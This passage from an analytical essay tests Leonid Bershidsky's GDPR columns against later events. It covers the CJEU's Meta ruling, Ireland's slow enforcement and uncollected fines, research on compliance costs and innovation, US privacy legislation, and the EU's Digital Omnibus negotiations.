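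The Düsseldorf court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR at all. On 4 July 2023 the Court ruled that it may, if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of a dominant position. The conditions are set out in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a case summary from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights:

- If the responsible privacy regulator has already decided on the same or similar terms, the competition authority must follow that decision.
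- If the regulator is still investigating, or has not looked at the terms, the competition authority must consult it and may have to wait.
- If the regulator does not object or does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may go ahead.

The Cartel Office had consulted the federal and Hamburg data protection commissioners, who supported its case. The Court's reasoning contradicts Bershidsky's view that antitrust and privacy are best kept separate. The Court reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, and that ignoring the privacy rules "would disregard the reality of this economic development" (quoted in the journal article *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, 2023). Competition authorities still cannot impose fines under the GDPR, and they have to defer to privacy regulators on what it means. These limits partly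 address his concern about regulators working at cross purposes.

The Court did not fully accept the Cartel Office's view of consent either. It held that people can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in judging whether they were free to refuse, and that the company must prove they were. In *Getting Clued Into The Interplay Between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law*, Ribera Martínez (2023) thought the judges had avoided the main dispute over how far antitrust authorities may apply the GDPR.

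The ruling also made it much harder for Facebook to process data without users' consent. A company can rely on its contract with the user only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the service, and the Court did not think that personalisation met this test. It also held that users of a social network could not reasonably expect it to process their data for targeted advertising. Bershidsky had wanted European courts to settle such questions, and the Court did so in the competition case that he thought should never have gone ahead.

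The German case ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal and the order became final. Users can now decide whether to link their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and whether Meta may add data from other companies' websites and apps. Meta also had to show prominent notices to people who had already agreed to have their data combined. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), these measures did not remove every concern, and the office made no finding on whether Meta complied with the GDPR. The office left further improvements to other authorities, including the European Commission under the Digital Markets Act.

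The Cartel Office obtained these changes without fining Meta, but doing so took more than five and a half years. Much of the delay came from litigation over the office's powers, which supports Bershidsky's point that mixing the two areas of law would complicate matters. Privacy regulators were not necessarily faster, though.

### Ireland as lead authority

On 21 September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over location data. It found Google had processed the data unlawfully and unfairly in two account settings, had kept it too long, and had not been open with users about it. Users might not have known Google was using their location to choose ads for them or infer their interests. The commission gave Google six months to comply.

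The decision covers the period from 25 May 2018 to 4 February 2020. Consumer organisations began complaining in 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), and the commission opened its inquiry in February 2020. The CNIL took eight months to get from complaint to fine. Its case was narrower, but that hardly explains a difference of about seven years. Bershidsky was right to worry about the move to Ireland.

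The Irish fine was eight times the size of the French one. Even so, at the exchange rate of January 2019 it came to only about four days of the regional revenue that Bershidsky had cited. It ranks fourth among the commission's largest fines:

| Company | Fine | Subject | Inquiry opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 |
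| TikTok | €530 million | Transfers of data to China | September 2021 | May 2025 |
| Meta (Instagram) | €405 million | Children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 |
| Google | €403 million | Location data | February 2020 | September 2026 |

Ireland has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country, so its regulator does not simply protect the companies based there. But other regulators are partly responsible for that total. In the case that led to the largest fine, the Irish commission proposed stopping Meta's data transfers without a financial penalty, and the European Data Protection Board ordered it to add one. The board's earlier ruling on noyb's complaints led to much higher fines over Facebook and Instagram than Ireland had proposed. In May 2021 the European Parliament called for infringement proceedings against Ireland over its enforcement of the GDPR.

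The commission has since become more productive, but its workload has grown faster. In 2025 it concluded 208 valid cross-border complaints, 43% more than the year before, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. It completed four large inquiries, with fines of just over €530 million, nearly all from the TikTok case. Individuals brought 16,160 new cases of all kinds that year, and the commission concluded 11,734.

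Collecting the fines is even harder. The commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so a company can delay payment for years by appealing. Bershidsky's prediction that the companies would pay fines has so far come true only in small part.

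In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on cross-border procedure to reduce the delays. It applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other regulators a draft decision, and up to 12 months more in complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. Under these rules, Ireland would have had to circulate a draft in the Google location case by about May 2022, more than four years before it announced the fine. The deadlines do not cover later disputes between regulators or appeals in national courts, so Google could still take years to pay.

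## The cost to business, and Europe compared with America

On 19 April 2018, Bershidsky wrote about Facebook's plan to move its non-European users to American terms. Facebook had just promised privacy choices to everyone, "no matter where they live". In the column, which TechCentral reprinted, Bershidsky argued that people with American contracts could not hold the company to the GDPR and would have only "toothless US privacy laws" to rely on.

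He thought Facebook wanted to limit its exposure to fines, which he put at up to $1.6 billion, or 4% of its 2017 revenue of $40.65 billion. But the move would not have lowered this maximum, which does not depend on how many users the law protects. At most, a regulator might have set a smaller fine because a breach affected fewer people.

"Toothless" was too strong. The United States had no general privacy law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. But Facebook had accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012, and in July 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion for breaking that order, about three times the maximum Bershidsky had calculated. Some states also had laws on particular kinds of data. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data, and in 2024 its parent, Meta,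 agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition. Each of these sums is far larger than the total Ireland has collected in GDPR fines.

Still, these penalties were for breaking an earlier promise or a narrow rule. American law did not generally require Facebook to have a legal basis for collecting data, and Bershidsky feared that its users elsewhere would lose the protection of such a requirement.

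In January 2019 he extended the contrast to Google's way of doing business, which he argued in The National was "incompatible with the region's emphasis on satisfaction for all stakeholders". On this view, Europeans expect a company to look after its users and suppliers as well as its shareholders. His only evidence was that Google was fighting European authorities over competition, privacy, copyright and tax. Those disputes fit a simpler explanation, that European governments found it easier to be strict with a foreign company. In March 2018 he had himself included traditional publishers among the businesses that played down how much data they collected.

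### Bloomberg's editorials

Bloomberg took the opposite side in two unsigned editorials. TechCentral republished both, crediting them to "Agency Staff": *EU may come to regret harsh new data rules* on 8 May 2018 and *Is Europe trying to kill the digital ad business?* on 23 January 2019. Bloomberg Businessweek printed a shorter version of the first, *The Wrong Way on Data*, without a byline. Bloomberg's editorial board gives its opinion in unsigned editorials. Bershidsky's columns carried a note that they did not necessarily reflect the board's views.

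The May editorial's main argument was about costs. Multinationals would spend an estimated $7.8 billion just to prepare for the GDPR. Facebook and Google could afford their share, but few small businesses would manage to comply fully, and many would also suffer from less effective advertising. A start-up needs legal advice and documentation before it has much revenue, while a large company can spread the same costs over millions of customers. The law could therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors, even though it was meant to restrain them.

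The board also expected the rules to hinder innovation. They might shut out many blockchain companies, complicate cloud computing and be incompatible with many systems that use artificial intelligence. Users would face endless "click to proceed" boxes that would irritate them greatly without informing them much better. The board acknowledged that the EU was addressing a real problem but thought people could not have both free services and complete privacy. It recommended that companies charge openly for privacy so users would learn what their data was worth.

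The January editorial was harsher and proposed a different remedy. Companies that agreed to good practices, such as using data only for limited purposes and vetting third parties, would get a regulator's stamp of approval. The model was the "information fiduciary", an idea associated with the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, under which companies that hold personal data owe their users duties like those a doctor or lawyer owes. Users could then recognise a trustworthy service without reading its privacy policy, but could still choose a less careful one.

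This would spare people the long documents that Bershidsky complained about, but voluntary seals have a poor record. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with the privacy seal of TRUSTe, an American certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The worst sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe was not strict enough to keep them out. Article 42 of the GDPR already provides for voluntary certification, but only in addition to the regulation's binding rules.

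The editorial's evidence on advertising was weak too. It reported that a quarter of EU businesses advertised online and that 78% of those used "contextual ads" that require data collection. Contextual ads are matched to the page or search, so they need much less personal data than ads based on a profile. Bershidsky had recommended contextual advertising in March 2018, when he described Telegram's plans.

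### The venture capital study

In November 2018 the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman published the first substantial evidence for the board's view, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. They used records of 21,726 funding deals from July 2017 to September 2018 in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They counted the deals and added up the money for each week in each American state and each of 24 EU countries, allowing for differences in unemployment, prices, interest rates and economic output.

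The economists used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much European investment changed after the GDPR took effect, subtracted the change in American investment over the same period, and attributed the remainder to the regulation. This works only if investment in Europe and America would have moved together without the GDPR, as it had before May 2018.

Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. Together, these figures would mean that European ventures raised about half as much as they would have if they had kept pace with American ones. The losses were greatest among companies up to three years old. Jia and colleagues estimated that these young companies might lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs, a range too wide to give much idea of the actual harm.

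The study has other limits. It covers only about four months under the GDPR, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. American venture investment was also unusually strong in 2018, so some of the European "fall" may reflect growth in America rather than a decline in Europe. But many American start-ups had to comply with the GDPR because they had European users. If the law reduced investment in them too, the comparison would understate its effect.

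### Bershidsky's replies

Bershidsky reported the study's results accurately in his Bloomberg Opinion column and conceded part of the case against the GDPR. He wrote that Google and Facebook had the lawyers to defend their sham compliance, so smaller companies ran the bigger risks. He also acknowledged early data suggesting that the two companies had strengthened their hold on digital advertising. But he thought anyone who now said "told you so" would be wrong, for three reasons.

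His first reason, despite the reprint's headline, was that the law seemed to have hurt the tech giants too. In the third quarter of 2017, Google's and Facebook's revenues grew at about the same rate in Europe as in North America, but a year later they were growing much more slowly in Europe.

The GDPR did not necessarily cause the slower quarter. Exchange rates probably explain part of it, because both companies report in dollars. The euro rose almost 7% against the dollar between the second and third quarters of 2017, which made European growth look better, but fell about 2% between the same quarters of 2018. Facebook's European advertising revenue reportedly rose 40% over 2018 as a whole, slightly more than its advertising revenue worldwide. That figure includes almost five months before the GDPR applied, but it does not suggest that the business was badly damaged.

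This reply also fits poorly with his main accusation, because the law should not have cost Google and Facebook much if they were only pretending to comply. In April he had argued more consistently that Facebook's ability to sell targeted ads might be "severely impaired" if it asked users a clear question. Apple tested something like this in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, more than 8% of its revenue the year before. So Bershidsky was probably right about the effect of a clear question, but in 2018 the GDPR had not yet made Facebook ask one.

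His second reason was that the data were incomplete. About 20% of the deals lacked an amount or a funding type, and the economists had to leave these out when they studied deal size. They could still count them, so the gap does little to explain the 17.6% fall in the number of deals. Bershidsky had better evidence from another research firm, PitchBook, whose data showed European venture activity dropping somewhat in the third quarter but roughly flat for the year, with software companies receiving a record share of the capital. Europe could have had a flat year and still fallen relative to a booming America, but a flat year is much less alarming.

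The third and most interesting reason was that the economists had not separated companies by business model. Bershidsky suggested that if money was leaving "data plundering" for other fields, Europeans would be no worse off and might become more competitive in the long run. The study made only a rough comparison, between health and finance ventures and all other technology ventures, and found no marked difference.

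The published version (*Marketing Science*, 2021) found the strongest effects among newer ventures, those that depended on data, and those that sold to consumers. This partly supports Bershidsky, since investors retreated most from the businesses the law was meant to affect. But a venture can depend on data without misusing it, and a medical start-up and an advertising broker may both need personal data. The results also do not show that the lost investment went to better companies.

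### Later research

Research on market concentration mostly supports the editorial board, at least for the first months. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that supplied more than 27,000 websites with tools for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

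The strongest evidence of lost innovation comes from apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and some may have been collecting data they had no good reason to hold. But nobody can tell which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also means losing some that people would have valued, a loss Bershidsky did not consider.

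Websites also lost visitors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 sites and more than 2.6 trillion visits. Weekly visits were down 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after eighteen. The smallest sites tended to lose most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained. The losses were linked to enforcement rather than to the date the law took effect, which matters for Bershidsky's argument because he wanted stricter enforcement. Lefrère and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, were more reassuring about news and media sites, finding a small drop in pages viewed per visitor but no clear effect on how much the sites published.

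*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for European companies. They stored 26% less data compared with similar American companies. This is a burden on business, but collecting less data is also one of the law's aims. None of these studies puts a value on the privacy people gained, so their evidence that the GDPR was costly doesn't establish that it was a mistake.

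### American law since 2018

Bershidsky predicted in April 2018 that privacy rules would "inevitably be tightened outside Europe someday, too". California adopted its Consumer Privacy Act ten weeks later. The law took effect in 2020 and lets people see their data, have it deleted and stop companies from selling it. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

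There is still no general federal law. House Republicans have proposed one, the SECURE Data Act, which was at the committee stage in June 2026. The chair of the full committee, Brett Guthrie, presented it as an alternative to the GDPR. The two differ most in what happens when a user does nothing:

| | GDPR | SECURE Data Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | The company needs a legal basis, in practice usually consent | Allowed until the user opts out |
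| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or another specific exception | Consent |
| Limit on collection | What is necessary for specified purposes | What is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company discloses |
| Enforcement | Data protection authorities; individuals can also sue | The FTC and state attorneys general; individuals cannot sue |

Supporters of the bill want one set of rules for the whole country, which would help small companies that cannot afford to follow 22 different laws. Critics object that the bill would override stronger state laws. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the committee that companies could keep using data as they pleased if they disclosed this in a policy that few people read. Bershidsky had made much the same complaint about the privacy policies of April 2018.

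Californians can now have all data brokers delete their data with a single request, while Europeans have to approach each broker separately. In this respect the GDPR does less than California's law about the brokers' files that worried Bershidsky in March 2018. Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, says the federal bill would prevent Californians from making such a request.

### The Digital Omnibus

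The EU is considering looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission hopes to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments to the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but those to the GDPR are not yet law.

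The Commission's most far-reaching idea was to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal for one company just because another could identify the person behind it. The European data protection authorities objected. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the change when they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

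The governments did accept a new article that would confirm that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explained that many developers already rely on this basis, but that its legality is disputed. People could still object to the use of their data. The article appeals to developers because they could hardly ask everyone whose name appears in billions of web pages. In *AI* (2026), noyb condemned the governments' position as creating "massive loopholes for AI". The change would move the GDPR away from Bershidsky's idea of it as a law that mainly makes companies ask for consent.

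The Commission's proposal on cookies was closer to what he had wanted. People could accept or refuse tracking once, for example in their browser, and websites would have to respect the choice. This would have dealt with the endless boxes that Bloomberg's board predicted in 2018, while still requiring consent. Campaigners who opposed the rest of the package welcomed this proposal.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France opposed the idea because they feared it would harm the European economy, and that the member states dropped it. They would instead let websites set cookies without consent for more purposes, including measuring their audience, and bar them from asking again for four months after a user has answered. Germany still voted against the final position, as did Austria and Estonia. Among other objections, Germany wanted the four-month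 pause cut to three. This doesn't fit easily with Bershidsky's picture of a Europe that puts all stakeholders first, because the governments rejected the simplest way for users to refuse tracking partly to protect European companies.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.
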